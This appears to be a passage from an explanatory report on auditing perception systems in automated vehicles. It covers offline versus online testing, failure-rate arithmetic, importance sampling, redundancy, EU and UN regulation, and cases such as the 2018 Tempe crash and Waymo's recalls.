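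Both kinds of failure, late detection and a sudden loss of confidence, had also appeared in simulation, so they aren't peculiar to CARLA's images. But two real runs can't show whether the simulator predicts how often these failures occur, or even which conditions cause them. The researchers report no real run with a fully visible sign, so the person in front of it may have caused only part of the effect. They describe the agreement as qualitative and acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur.

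A human driver controlled the real car in both runs, so the detectors' mistakes had no effect on the driving. Vassilev and colleagues provide some evidence that errors found in simulation also occur in real images, but none that these errors cause a car to fail to stop.

### How small errors become driving failures

In an offline test, the network processes a fixed recording, so its output does not affect the next image. In an online test, the output controls a real or simulated vehicle, and the next image shows the view from the vehicle's new position.

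Early comparisons found that offline tests missed many failures. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, tested Autumn and Chauffeur in 50 simulated scenarios. They counted an average steering error of 2.5° or more as an offline failure, and a deviation of about a metre or more from the centre of the lane as an online failure. Every scenario that failed offline also failed online, but 22 of Autumn's online failures and 17 of Chauffeur's did not appear offline.

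Their 2021 study added Komanda and used 90 scenarios:

| Network | Passed both | Failed online only | Failed offline only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Together, the networks failed online in 224 of 270 cases (83%), and the offline test missed 150 of those failures (67%). Of the 76 cases that failed offline, 74 also failed online, but much of that overlap would be expected by chance because the online failure rate was so high. The two exceptions were close to the thresholds, and Ul Haq and colleagues think the vehicle would have strayed further on a longer road.

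#### The arithmetic of a small steering error

In one of these scenarios, the steering error was always less than 1°, yet the vehicle strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. A constant steering error can do this because it makes the vehicle keep turning. For small angles, the sideways deviation after t seconds is roughly

y = v²δt² / (2L)

where v is the speed, δ is the error in the angle of the front wheels in radians, and L is the distance between the axles. For a car with L = 2.7 metres travelling at 30 km/h, an error of 0.5° moves it 11 centimetres off course after one second, 45 centimetres after two and a metre after three. An offline test would record a harmless-looking 0.5° every time.

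The offline threshold may have contributed to the disagreement. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5° because they calculated that it would move a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is right for a car travelling in a straight line 2.5° off course, but if the front wheels stayed 2.5° off, the path would curve and the car would deviate much further. The researchers report that many disagreements remained with a stricter threshold of 1.25°. The rank correlation between offline error and deviation, which doesn't depend on any threshold, was below 0.5 for all three networks.

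Small errors don't always accumulate. Errors to the left and right may cancel out, and a network that detects it is off-centre can steer back. The average size of the errors doesn't measure their direction or the network's ability to recover.

Recovery is difficult partly because the vehicle may reach positions that are missing from the training data. If a human driver stayed near the centre of the lane, the recording contains few images from near the edge. When the vehicle drifts there, the network has to steer from an unfamiliar view, so it makes larger errors and the vehicle drifts further. *LaWanle* (2026) describes these compounding errors as a problem for newer driving models that learn by copying human drivers. A common remedy is to add training examples that start off course and return to the lane.

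Each online simulation took Ul Haq and colleagues as long as 20 to 30 minutes, so they looked for conditions in which an offline test would be enough. No rule they found predicted agreement between the two tests with more than about 71% accuracy. The rules also differed between networks, so an auditor couldn't rely on one network's rule when testing another.

#### Whether newer offline tests do better

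An offline test can also report a failure that doesn't matter. If a recorded driver slowed down behind a cyclist, a network that safely overtakes will have a large error compared with the recording. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists this as one of several structural reasons why offline and online results disagree. Ul Haq and colleagues hardly saw this kind of false failure, probably because there is usually only one correct way to keep to a lane.

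NAVSIM, a newer offline benchmark, addresses this by simulating each planned path for a short time and scoring it for safety and progress. It doesn't feed the network camera images from along that path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, an online test in simulation. For the eight driving methods with complete results on both, the rank correlation was 0.90. Older measures of distance from the recorded path had shown no reliable relationship with online driving.

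The ranking still contained clear reversals, and the correlation was weaker for safety. NAVSIM's collision score correlated with the overall online score at only 0.45, which could easily occur by chance with eight methods. The best single predictor was progress along the route, at 0.83. Very cautious methods did well on NAVSIM but lost points online for driving slowly or running out of time. A high overall correlation can therefore help a developer choose between methods, but an auditor can't infer from it whether a particular fault will cause a collision.

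*DriveE2E* (2025) defends offline tests that use difficult and varied scenarios. In its comparison, AD-MLP had the largest offline error and also drove worst online. A very bad offline result may well be a warning, as it was for Ul Haq and colleagues. *DriveE2E* still considers online tests essential, and *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that offline tests cannot measure accumulated errors, recovery, or interactions with other road users.

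### How the rest of the vehicle can absorb an error

The steering networks above control the vehicle directly, so their errors change how it moves. In a system with separate modules, the effect of a detector's error depends on the software and sensors around it.

Tracking is one safeguard. A tracker links detections of the same object from one frame to the next, and can keep a pedestrian's predicted position for a short time when the detector misses that person. Suppose that a detector runs ten times a second and misses 20% of pedestrians across all frames, and that the tracker drops a person after five misses in a row. These two detectors would have the same offline miss rate:

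- The first misses each pedestrian in a random 20% of frames. The chance that it misses someone in any particular five consecutive frames is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so the tracker covers nearly all of the misses.
- The second finds four out of five pedestrians in every frame and never finds the fifth. The tracker has no earlier detection of that person to continue, so the planner never receives a position to avoid.

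A detector that relies on crosswalks is likely to resemble the second one, because a crosswalk that is missing from a scene is missing in every frame. An auditor should therefore count how many people the detector misses for long periods, as well as how many boxes it misses overall.

The stop sign at 10 miles per hour was an intermediate case. The score was low for about three metres, which the vehicle would cover in 0.7 to 1.3 seconds at the driver's speed of 5 to 10 miles per hour. A tracker that allowed half a second of misses would have dropped the sign, while one with a longer memory for fixed objects would have kept it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a sudden drop like this could cause a vehicle to stop braking.

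Other sensors can help because they may fail in different conditions. A lidar can measure a person's shape whether or not there is a crosswalk nearby. The test car in the stop-sign study had lidar and radar, but the researchers used only its camera, so their results don't show how all the sensors together would have performed. However, a network that combines camera and lidar data can also learn to associate pedestrians with crosswalks, so an extra sensor doesn't guarantee an independent check.

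Combining information can also introduce errors. In *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied vehicles that receive data from other vehicles and roadside sensors. This data can reveal someone hidden behind a parked van, but it can also make the vehicle lose track of an object its own sensors had detected correctly, or report one that isn't there. The researchers found that more errors in the combined perception may lead to more driving violations, such as collisions or leaving the road.

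The planner and brakes may absorb a late detection if there is enough distance left. Vassilev and colleagues use a simple formula for the stopping distance in metres:

d = sr/3.6 + s²/(250f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction between the tyres and the road. At 25 miles per hour (40 km/h) on dry asphalt, with f = 0.75, the car travels about 11 metres during a one-second reaction time and another 9 metres while braking. The detectors in the real run reached the required score only about 13 metres before the sign, so this car would have stopped too late. A system that reacted in 0.3 seconds would need about 12 metres and could just stop in time. Whether a detection error causes a violation therefore depends partly on how quickly the vehicle reacts.

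For a crosswalk fault, an auditor could run the complete driving software through the same simulated street with and without the crosswalk, keeping the pedestrian's movements the same. The auditor would then compare when the vehicle starts to brake, how close it comes to the person, and whether it hits them. Each version should be run several times. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that some simulators give different outcomes when the same test runs twice, so a difference between two single runs may have nothing to do with the crosswalk.

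### Simulated cars and physical cars

An online test in a simulator can measure accumulated errors, but its images, tyres and brakes are still simulated. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) made an early direct comparison with physical driving. They tested three networks that steer along a track, using a one-sixteenth-scale car and a detailed simulated copy of it.

In normal driving, the networks' steering outputs were statistically indistinguishable in the two settings, but the cars' paths and the networks' uncertainty about their outputs differed. Matching individual outputs was therefore not enough to reproduce the driving. Part of the difference in the paths may come from measurement, since the researchers had to use another network to estimate the physical car's position from its camera images.

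The researchers also ran 642 simulations in which they altered the images. General degradation of the images made the physical car fail more often and more severely than the simulated one. But the physical car was more robust to adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors. The simulator therefore underestimated failures from degraded images and overestimated failures from adversarial ones, so no single correction factor could have converted its results into physical ones.

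The adversarial result is a reason for caution about optimised inputs, because they come from a similar search. An image that works well in a simulator may have less effect after a physical camera has recorded it. The same caution applies to Vassilev and colleagues' altered stop signs, which they tested only in simulation. In one clear-weather scenario, the detectors' average score for an altered sign was about 0.40 at the stopping distance and didn't stay high until the car was about eight metres from it.

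The simulator was still useful for choosing physical tests. Stocco and colleagues found they could halve the number of physical runs by using the networks' uncertainty in simulation to decide which tests to repeat.

#### Adding virtual objects to a real view

Simulated images and simulated vehicle movement can both cause a mismatch with reality. To find out which matters more, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared four kinds of test with another small car:

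| Test | What the software sees | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | simulated images | simulated car |
| Vehicle in the loop | simulated images | real car |
| Mixed reality | real images with virtual objects added | real car |
| Physical test | real images | real car |

Researchers ran hundreds of tests of lane keeping and obstacle avoidance on two indoor tracks, using a driving system with separate modules and a single end-to-end network. Differences in what the sensors recorded affected the driving more than differences in how the car moved. Mixed reality reproduced the failures of the physical tests better than full simulation or vehicle-in-the-loop testing did.

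In mixed reality, the program follows the car's position with cameras around the track, draws the virtual object from the matching viewpoint, and places it over the live camera image. For depth measurements, it keeps the closer surface at each point, so a virtual obstacle can hide a real wall but not a closer real object.

This would suit a crosswalk test. A real car could approach a virtual pedestrian on a closed road, first with painted stripes and then without them, and nobody would be in danger. The road, lighting and braking would be real, but because the pedestrian would still be synthetic, the auditor would have to check that the detector responds similarly to virtual and real people.

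These experiments used small cars at low speed, without traffic. *Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles and Robot Swarms* (2025) treats the move to full-size vehicles as a separate gap, with differences in perception, vehicle control, and position estimates. The finding that sensor images matter more than vehicle movement may not hold for a heavy car braking on a wet road. The number of failures on an indoor track also can't be used to estimate the number on city streets.

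## From a list of faults to a failure rate

An audit can produce a list of faults, such as "the detector misses more people when no crosswalk is in view". To turn that list into a failure rate, the auditor must also know how often the vehicle encounters each condition, how often the detector makes an error in that condition, and how often those errors cause harm.

### The formula

For failures that begin with a perception error, the rate per kilometre is

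rate = Σ eᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ

The sum covers every condition i, such as "pedestrian crossing at a crosswalk" or "pedestrian crossing elsewhere". The exposure eᵢ is the number of encounters per kilometre, pᵢ is the chance of an error in one encounter, and hᵢ is the chance that the error causes harm. The conditions must not overlap, or the sum will count some encounters twice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vehicle meets a crossing pedestrian 0.02 times per kilometre. The detector misses 5% of these pedestrians, and one miss in 1,000 causes a collision. The collision rate is then 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000001 per kilometre, or one collision per million kilometres.

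Exposure to a condition is estimated from driving records for the area where the vehicle will operate. The chance of an error comes from real recordings of that condition, and the chance of harm comes from online tests of the whole vehicle. An audit with synthetic images mainly helps estimate the chance of an error, by showing which conditions to measure.

The 5% must also be a share of encounters, not of boxes, since a tracker can cover scattered misses.

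When all three numbers are estimates, their errors can multiply. If each could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. The collision rate in the example could then be anything from one per 37,000 kilometres to one per 27 million.

### How exposure changes the result

Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians on crosswalks and 6% of those crossing elsewhere. In a district where 20% of pedestrians cross away from a crosswalk, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. In a district where 60% do, it is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 6% = 4%. If the other numbers stay the same, the detector causes 0.4 collisions per million kilometres in the first district and 0.8 in the second.

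The chance of harm may also differ between conditions, since vehicles may travel faster between crosswalks. If one miss in 200 causes a collision there, compared with one in 1,000 at a crosswalk, the rates become about 1.4 and 3.7 collisions per million kilometres.

An auditor who multiplies averages will underestimate the collision rate here. In the district with the 2% miss rate, the average chance of harm across all encounters is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.0018. Multiplying the averages gives 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.0018, or about 0.7 collisions per million kilometres, which is half the correct figure. The misses are concentrated in the conditions where they are most likely to cause harm, so the auditor has to multiply within each condition before adding the results.

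### Giving synthetic images a weight

Dangerous conditions are often rare, so ordinary driving provides few examples of them. Importance sampling is a standard statistical remedy. The auditor deliberately tests rare conditions too often, then gives each result a weight that corrects for this:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability density of the image x on the road, and q(x) is its density in the test. The sum of the weights of the images that cause errors, divided by the total number of test images, estimates the error rate on the road.

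Suppose one encounter in 1,000 happens in fog, and an auditor generates 1,000 scenes, half of them foggy. Each foggy scene gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each clear one gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 100 foggy scenes and 5 clear ones, the unweighted miss rate is 10.5%. The weighted rate is (100 × 0.002 + 5 × 1.998)/1,000, or about 1.0%.

This works only if every image that could cause an error on the road has some chance of appearing in the test. The auditor must also know how over-represented each image is, at least relative to the others.

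#### Why the most extreme image has no usable weight

Activation maximisation meets neither requirement. With the same settings and starting noise, the search always returns the same image, so all of the probability in q is on that image, and the images that cause errors on the road have no chance of appearing. The optimised image gets a weight of zero, because a camera has essentially no chance of recording those exact pixel values.

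Running the search from many starting points produces varied images, but the auditor normally can't calculate how likely the search was to reach each one, and so still can't compute the weights.

#### Why tilted samples would have one

The tilted distribution that Zhou and colleagues use to study a network's features, in which high-scoring images are more common than in nature, doesn't have this problem. They didn't propose it for estimating failure rates, but the weights follow directly from their formula:

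1. The tilted distribution is q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z, where s is the score, β sets how strongly the score counts, and Z is the average of exp(βs(x)) over natural images.
2. Dividing p(x) by q(x) cancels p(x) and leaves w(x) = Z exp(−βs(x)).
3. Z is the same for every image, so the auditor can avoid calculating it by dividing by the sum of the weights:

error rate ≈ Σ f(xᵢ) exp(−βs(xᵢ)) / Σ exp(−βs(xᵢ))

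Here f(xᵢ) is 1 if the image xᵢ causes an error and 0 if it doesn't. The auditor needs only these values and the scores.

Suppose that in a collection of empty streets, 90% of images have a pedestrian score of 0, 9% score 1 and 1% score 3. If half of the images that score 3 cause a false alarm and no others do, the true false-alarm rate is 0.5%. With β = 1, a sample of 200 tilted images would contain about 134 with a score of 0, 36 with a score of 1 and 30 with a score of 3. About 15 of them would cause a false alarm, compared with about one in a sample of 200 ordinary images. The weighted estimate is 15e⁻³ / (134 + 36e⁻¹ + 30e⁻³), or 0.5%, which matches the true rate.

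A large β makes the weights very uneven. With β = 2, an image with a score of 0 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of 3, so the estimate depends heavily on how many low-scoring images happen to be in the sample.

The more serious difficulty is that p has to match the distribution of scenes on real roads. In practice, a diffusion model stands in for p, so the calculation gives the error rate on the scenes that model generates. If the model shows 20% of pedestrians away from crosswalks and the real figure is 60%, the auditor could estimate a miss rate of 2% when the true rate is 4%, even with perfect sampling. EnergyDPS also only approximates the tilted distribution, which adds an error of unknown size.

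An auditor can correct for known differences between the synthetic test set and real driving by estimating the error rate in each condition and weighting it by how common that condition is in driving records. This doesn't correct for differences that nobody has measured, such as how often people wear dark clothes or stand partly behind a parked car.

### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail, rather than the most extreme input. An early application was aircraft collision avoidance. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to perception by looking for ways that rain could make a lidar system lose track of other vehicles.

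They used 123 recorded scenes, each 20 seconds long and in clear weather, and added simulated rain. Their program works as follows:

1. Take the next lidar scan and choose a random number that determines how the rain removes, shifts or reflects its points.
2. Run the detector, the tracker and the software that predicts where other vehicles will go.
3. Stop if there is a failure, such as a lost vehicle or a position that is wrong by more than two metres.
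4. Otherwise, add the logarithm of the disturbance's probability to the total reward and continue. Subtract a large penalty if the scene ends without a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure earns the highest reward. The search tries up to 2,000 sequences per scene and concentrates on the most promising ones.

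In a simpler test, each lidar point on a chosen vehicle had a 10% chance of disappearing, so each additional missing point made a disturbance nine times less likely. The search found that removing 15 points from a single scan was enough to make the software predict that the vehicle was travelling in the opposite direction. A method that attacks the detector directly removed 112 points over several scans.

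The table shows the share of scenes in which each method found a tracking or prediction failure. Heavy rain means 20 to 40 millimetres per hour, and lighter rain means 5 to 15.

| Search method | Heavy rain | Lighter rain |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 51.2% | 31.7% |
| Random search | 25.1% | 22.1% |

The direct attack, which didn't simulate rain, found failures in 69.1% of scenes. But it removed about 8% of the points on the affected vehicle, while adaptive stress testing removed less than 0.1%. Delecki and colleagues consider disturbances this aggressive unlikely in the real world.

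They call these percentages failure rates, but a scene counts as a failure if the search finds even one failing sequence. If each random attempt had a one in 2,000 chance of causing a failure, 2,000 attempts would still find a failure in 63% of scenes.

The probability of the most likely failure isn't a failure rate either. If a million different sequences each have a one in a billion chance of occurring and all of them cause a failure, the total probability of failure is one in 1,000, not one in a billion. To get a rate per kilometre, the auditor would need to know both that total and how often the vehicle meets rain that heavy.

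The same kind of search could still improve a crosswalk audit. It could vary the light, the pedestrian's clothing and the distance to the nearest crosswalk, using probabilities from driving records. It would then favour a person in a dark coat at dusk over a strange pattern of pixels, so the auditor would know which failures to measure first.

### What failure-free driving can prove

The most direct way to measure a failure rate is to drive and count failures. If the rate is p per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately exp(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n failure-free kilometres, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about

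3 / n

A million failure-free kilometres shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most three per million kilometres. For 99.99% confidence, the limit is 9.2 per million kilometres. If one failure occurs during the test, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7 per million kilometres.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test…* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) applies this bound to road deaths in Germany. In 2019 the country had 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million. A vehicle would have to drive 750 million kilometres without a death to show that its death rate is no higher.

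They argue that people will expect automated vehicles to be at least ten times safer, and that perception errors should account for no more than half of the remaining risk. Together, these conditions raise the required distance to 15 billion kilometres. At one image for every ten metres, people would have to label 1.5 trillion images, which would cost more than €1 trillion. Automatic labelling could lower the cost, but the required distance would stay the same.

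*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation for vehicles entering the market. Showing directly that vehicles meet this target would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or about three and a half years for 1,000 vehicles driving day and night.

By 2026, Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles (320 million kilometres) without a human driver. But a company collects most of this evidence after deployment, and the bound applies only while the software and driving conditions stay much the same. A major update to the detector could make the earlier driving much less informative.

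#### Testing each part separately

Measuring the parts of the formula separately takes far less driving than measuring the collision rate directly. The 3/n bound also works for encounters, so detecting 300 pedestrians away from crosswalks without a miss would show that the detector misses at most 1% of such people. At 0.02 encounters per kilometre, with 20% of them away from a crosswalk, a vehicle would meet 300 such pedestrians in about 75,000 kilometres. Showing that there is at most one collision per million kilometres would take three million kilometres without a collision.

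The saving depends on knowing how often a miss causes harm. An auditor would need 3,000 misses without a collision to show that at most one in 1,000 causes harm, and nobody could responsibly stage those with real people. The estimate has to come largely from simulation or from tests with dummies on a track.

The formula also leaves out any condition the auditor didn't think to include, though a long drive can reveal the resulting faults by chance. A developer who calculates one collision per million kilometres but observes five should therefore look for a missing condition.

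### Redundant sensors with shared weaknesses

Another way to reduce testing is to give the vehicle two perception systems, such as one for the camera and one for the lidar, and let either one trigger braking. If each misses one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person only once in a million encounters. Developers could then test each system to the much easier standard of one miss in 1,000.

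Gottschalk and colleagues show how much this depends on independence. If both systems have the same small error probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both fail is approximately

ρp + p²

With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, the chance that both systems miss is 0.000011, 11 times as high as for independent systems. With ρ = 0.6 it is about 0.0006, so the second system catches less than half of the first system's misses.

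The researchers also calculated that, in their most favourable scenario, two independent systems would reduce the number of labelled images developers need from 1.5 trillion to about 52 million. With a correlation of only 0.01, developers would still need about 37 billion.

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or simple photographs, and measured the correlation between their errors. It ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Training each network on separate images lowered the correlation, but changing the network's design made little difference. Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but made them less accurate.

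They imitated multiple sensors by showing networks the same three-dimensional digit from different directions. This reduced the correlation more, but not enough to achieve the full saving. These were small networks on toy tasks, and the researchers warn that the results don't directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar. They also argue, more generally, that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as many images as testing the whole system directly.

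A shared weakness away from crosswalks is enough to correlate two systems' errors. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss 1% of pedestrians on crosswalks and 6% elsewhere, and their errors are otherwise independent. If 20% of pedestrians are away from crosswalks, each system misses 2% overall. If the errors were fully independent, both systems would miss the same pedestrian 0.02², or 0.04%, of the time. The correct figure is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.06² = 0.08%, twice as high, although the correlation between their errors is only about 0.02. Nine out of ten of these joint misses involve people away from crosswalks.

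Letting either system trigger braking also increases false alarms, since each adds its own. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. The vehicle's designers have to choose a balance, and an auditor needs to test the combination they chose.

### Simulated evidence under current rules

European and UN rules accept simulated evidence, but manufacturers have to show that it is credible. The 2022 EU regulation, which is still in force, allows simulation especially for situations that are difficult to test on a track or on the road, provided that manufacturers compare the simulated results with physical tests. Simulation can't replace the physical tests that the regulation requires.

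The regulation lists five properties that make a simulation credible:

- capability: what the simulation can do, and the risks of using it;
- accuracy: how well it reproduces real data;
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are;
- usability: what training and experience its users need;
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits the vehicle and the conditions where it will drive.

An image generator used to validate a driving system would presumably have to meet the same standard. Accuracy would probably be the hardest property to demonstrate, because a generated scene can look right and produce outputs similar to those from a real scene even when the network relies on different evidence.

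The EU rules are unusually relevant to the crosswalk example because they list pedestrians crossing inside and outside a crosswalk as separate events. The vehicle should respond to both by yielding, slowing down or stopping. Manufacturers also have to show that the vehicle adds no risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so a good average on crosswalks shouldn't make up for a poor result elsewhere.

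The physical tests are too few to measure a failure rate. A vehicle that randomly failed to react to 6% of people away from crosswalks would still pass ten such tests in a row 54% of the time. Passing them rules out gross faults, but the evidence for a low failure rate has to come from the manufacturer's own data.

The European Commission's 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, removed the annual limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type for vehicles that park themselves in car parks, but left the rules on simulation unchanged.

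#### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

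At a March meeting, Japan's representative described the draft UN rules as putting less weight on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety case, safety management and monitoring of vehicles in service, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach gives manufacturers more freedom to use evidence from synthetic images, but the outcome also depends more on how well assessors can judge that evidence.

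A guide to interpreting the new rules was still in draft when the forum voted. A separate UN proposal covers virtual testing of vehicles more generally. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that most participants in a May workshop wanted to base this proposal on the driverless regulation, but that several points still needed agreement, including credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins.

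The forum adopted a parallel global technical regulation for countries that belong to a different vehicle agreement, including the United States. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each of these countries then has to start its own process to bring the rules into national law, and may conclude that it can't.

#### Industry standards

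ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a detector that works as designed but misses a pedestrian. The EU regulation requires assessors to be competent in its preliminary version. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with the safety of AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. All three standards allow simulated tests, but developers have to justify relying on them.

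None of this supplies the exposure for a particular city. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to support the assumptions in their test scenarios with evidence such as recorded driving and accident data. If they depart from the scenario parameters it lists, they also need monitoring data from vehicles in service, which an audit before deployment can't provide.

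## Failures on the road, and whether an audit could have predicted them

The most convincing check on an audit would be to compare its predictions with the errors the vehicles later made. Two searches of the preprint archive arXiv found no studies that compare an audit or another pre-release perception test with failure rates on the road. The searches didn't cover journals, news or the wider web, so such a study may exist.

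### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes simulated driving tests in which perception errors were introduced deliberately. Missed detections and blind regions raised the odds of an accident most. Missed detections also occur in real fleets, but the researchers don't count those incidents as confirmation of the simulation results, because the public reports don't show how often the vehicles met the same conditions without an incident.

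The simulation also shows how a correct audit could look wrong, because an auditor who correctly reported a 1% fault rate would have found no rise in accidents to confirm it. At that rate, the odds of an accident were 0.64 times the odds without faults, which was not a statistically significant difference. A 5% fault rate made no significant difference either.

Other work measures how well an audit finds failures in a set of recordings. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) presents a method that picks test images by a risk score, which is higher for small pedestrians, crowds and people who may be partly hidden. The critical-failure discovery rate was 98.5% for the images with the highest risk scores, compared with 34% for randomly chosen images. The detector missed 87.3% of the pedestrians in the high-risk set. The method finds failures efficiently, but because it selects difficult images,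 the miss rate is not an estimate of how often the detector would miss pedestrians on the road.

Companies have both test results and road data. When Waymo (2023) published results from its first million driverless miles, it cited its reconstructions of fatal crashes and its collision-avoidance tests as further support for the same conclusion, not as a forecast to check against those miles. Waymo's current safety page also treats the two separately, describing the road data as "retrospective validation" and using the company's safety case to address readiness.

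Without a direct comparison, the best available evidence is the record of individual failures.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was outside a crosswalk, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

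The vehicle's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path", according to the NTSB finding quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 100 metres in that time. By the formula that Vassilev and colleagues use, a car with a one-second reaction time can stop from that speed in about 40 metres on dry asphalt.

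According to *Blind Spot*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the system kept changing its label for her during those seconds. Each change reset the tracking, so the system didn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. About 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to swerve around what it treated as a stationary object, then identified a moving bicycle and abandoned the plan. Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because both behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually. Fortune (2019) reports that the safety driver was watching a video.

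Smart Cities Dive reports that the system also didn't classify the woman as a pedestrian, or predict that she would cross, because she wasn't in a crosswalk. A detector that relies on painted stripes could fail in a similar way, but the cause here was probably different. The article attributes the failure to Uber not having programmed the system to react to jaywalkers, which suggests a gap in the design rather than an association that a network had learned from photographs. The article may not be fully reliable, because it lists "pedestrian" among the labels the system gave her, which conflicts with the NTSB's account.

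Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Because this tests a repair against a crash Uber already knew about, it doesn't show that an earlier test would have found the fault.

### Waymo's recalls, 2024 to 2026

When a US manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it files a recall report with NHTSA. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts six Waymo recalls up to June 2026, and two more followed in November.

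Perception played its clearest part in a collision with a utility pole. On 21 May 2024, a driverless car hit a wooden pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that had to coincide:

- the pole was within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface;
- the perception system gave it a low "damage score";
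- it was in the car's intended path;
- nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score there, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. If so, the system could have detected the pole perfectly and still hit it. An auditor who checked only bounding boxes and class labels would have missed the fault.

An earlier recall was due to a wrong prediction. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car misjudged where the pickup would go and hit it, and several minutes later a second Waymo car did the same. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo calls the configuration exceptionally rare. But cars with the same software share the same weakness, so their failures aren't independent when a rare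 hazard does appear.

In two other recalls, the cars responded to the hazard and then did the wrong thing. Waymo cars stopped or slowed for school buses with flashing lights, then set off again too early. The cause was a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this behaviour before a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend. After that, the software sometimes treated the car as being in the bus's way. Waymo reports 12 citations and no collisions in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An audit of the previous release could have been correct without predicting this failure.

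The other recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway recalls are harder to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events in which Waymo cars entered construction zones. In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, cars drove past ramp closure signs they didn't recognise. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes the problem to software that put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

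By 29 June, every driverless car had an update that improved recognition, changed the priorities and slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. A day after three cars drove into an active construction zone, another briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were holding back traffic.

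California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's freeway operations, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 events. The November recall seems to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. A separate recall filed the same day covers cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

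Because the June update changed recognition and priorities together, the later incidents don't reveal which of the two was still at fault.

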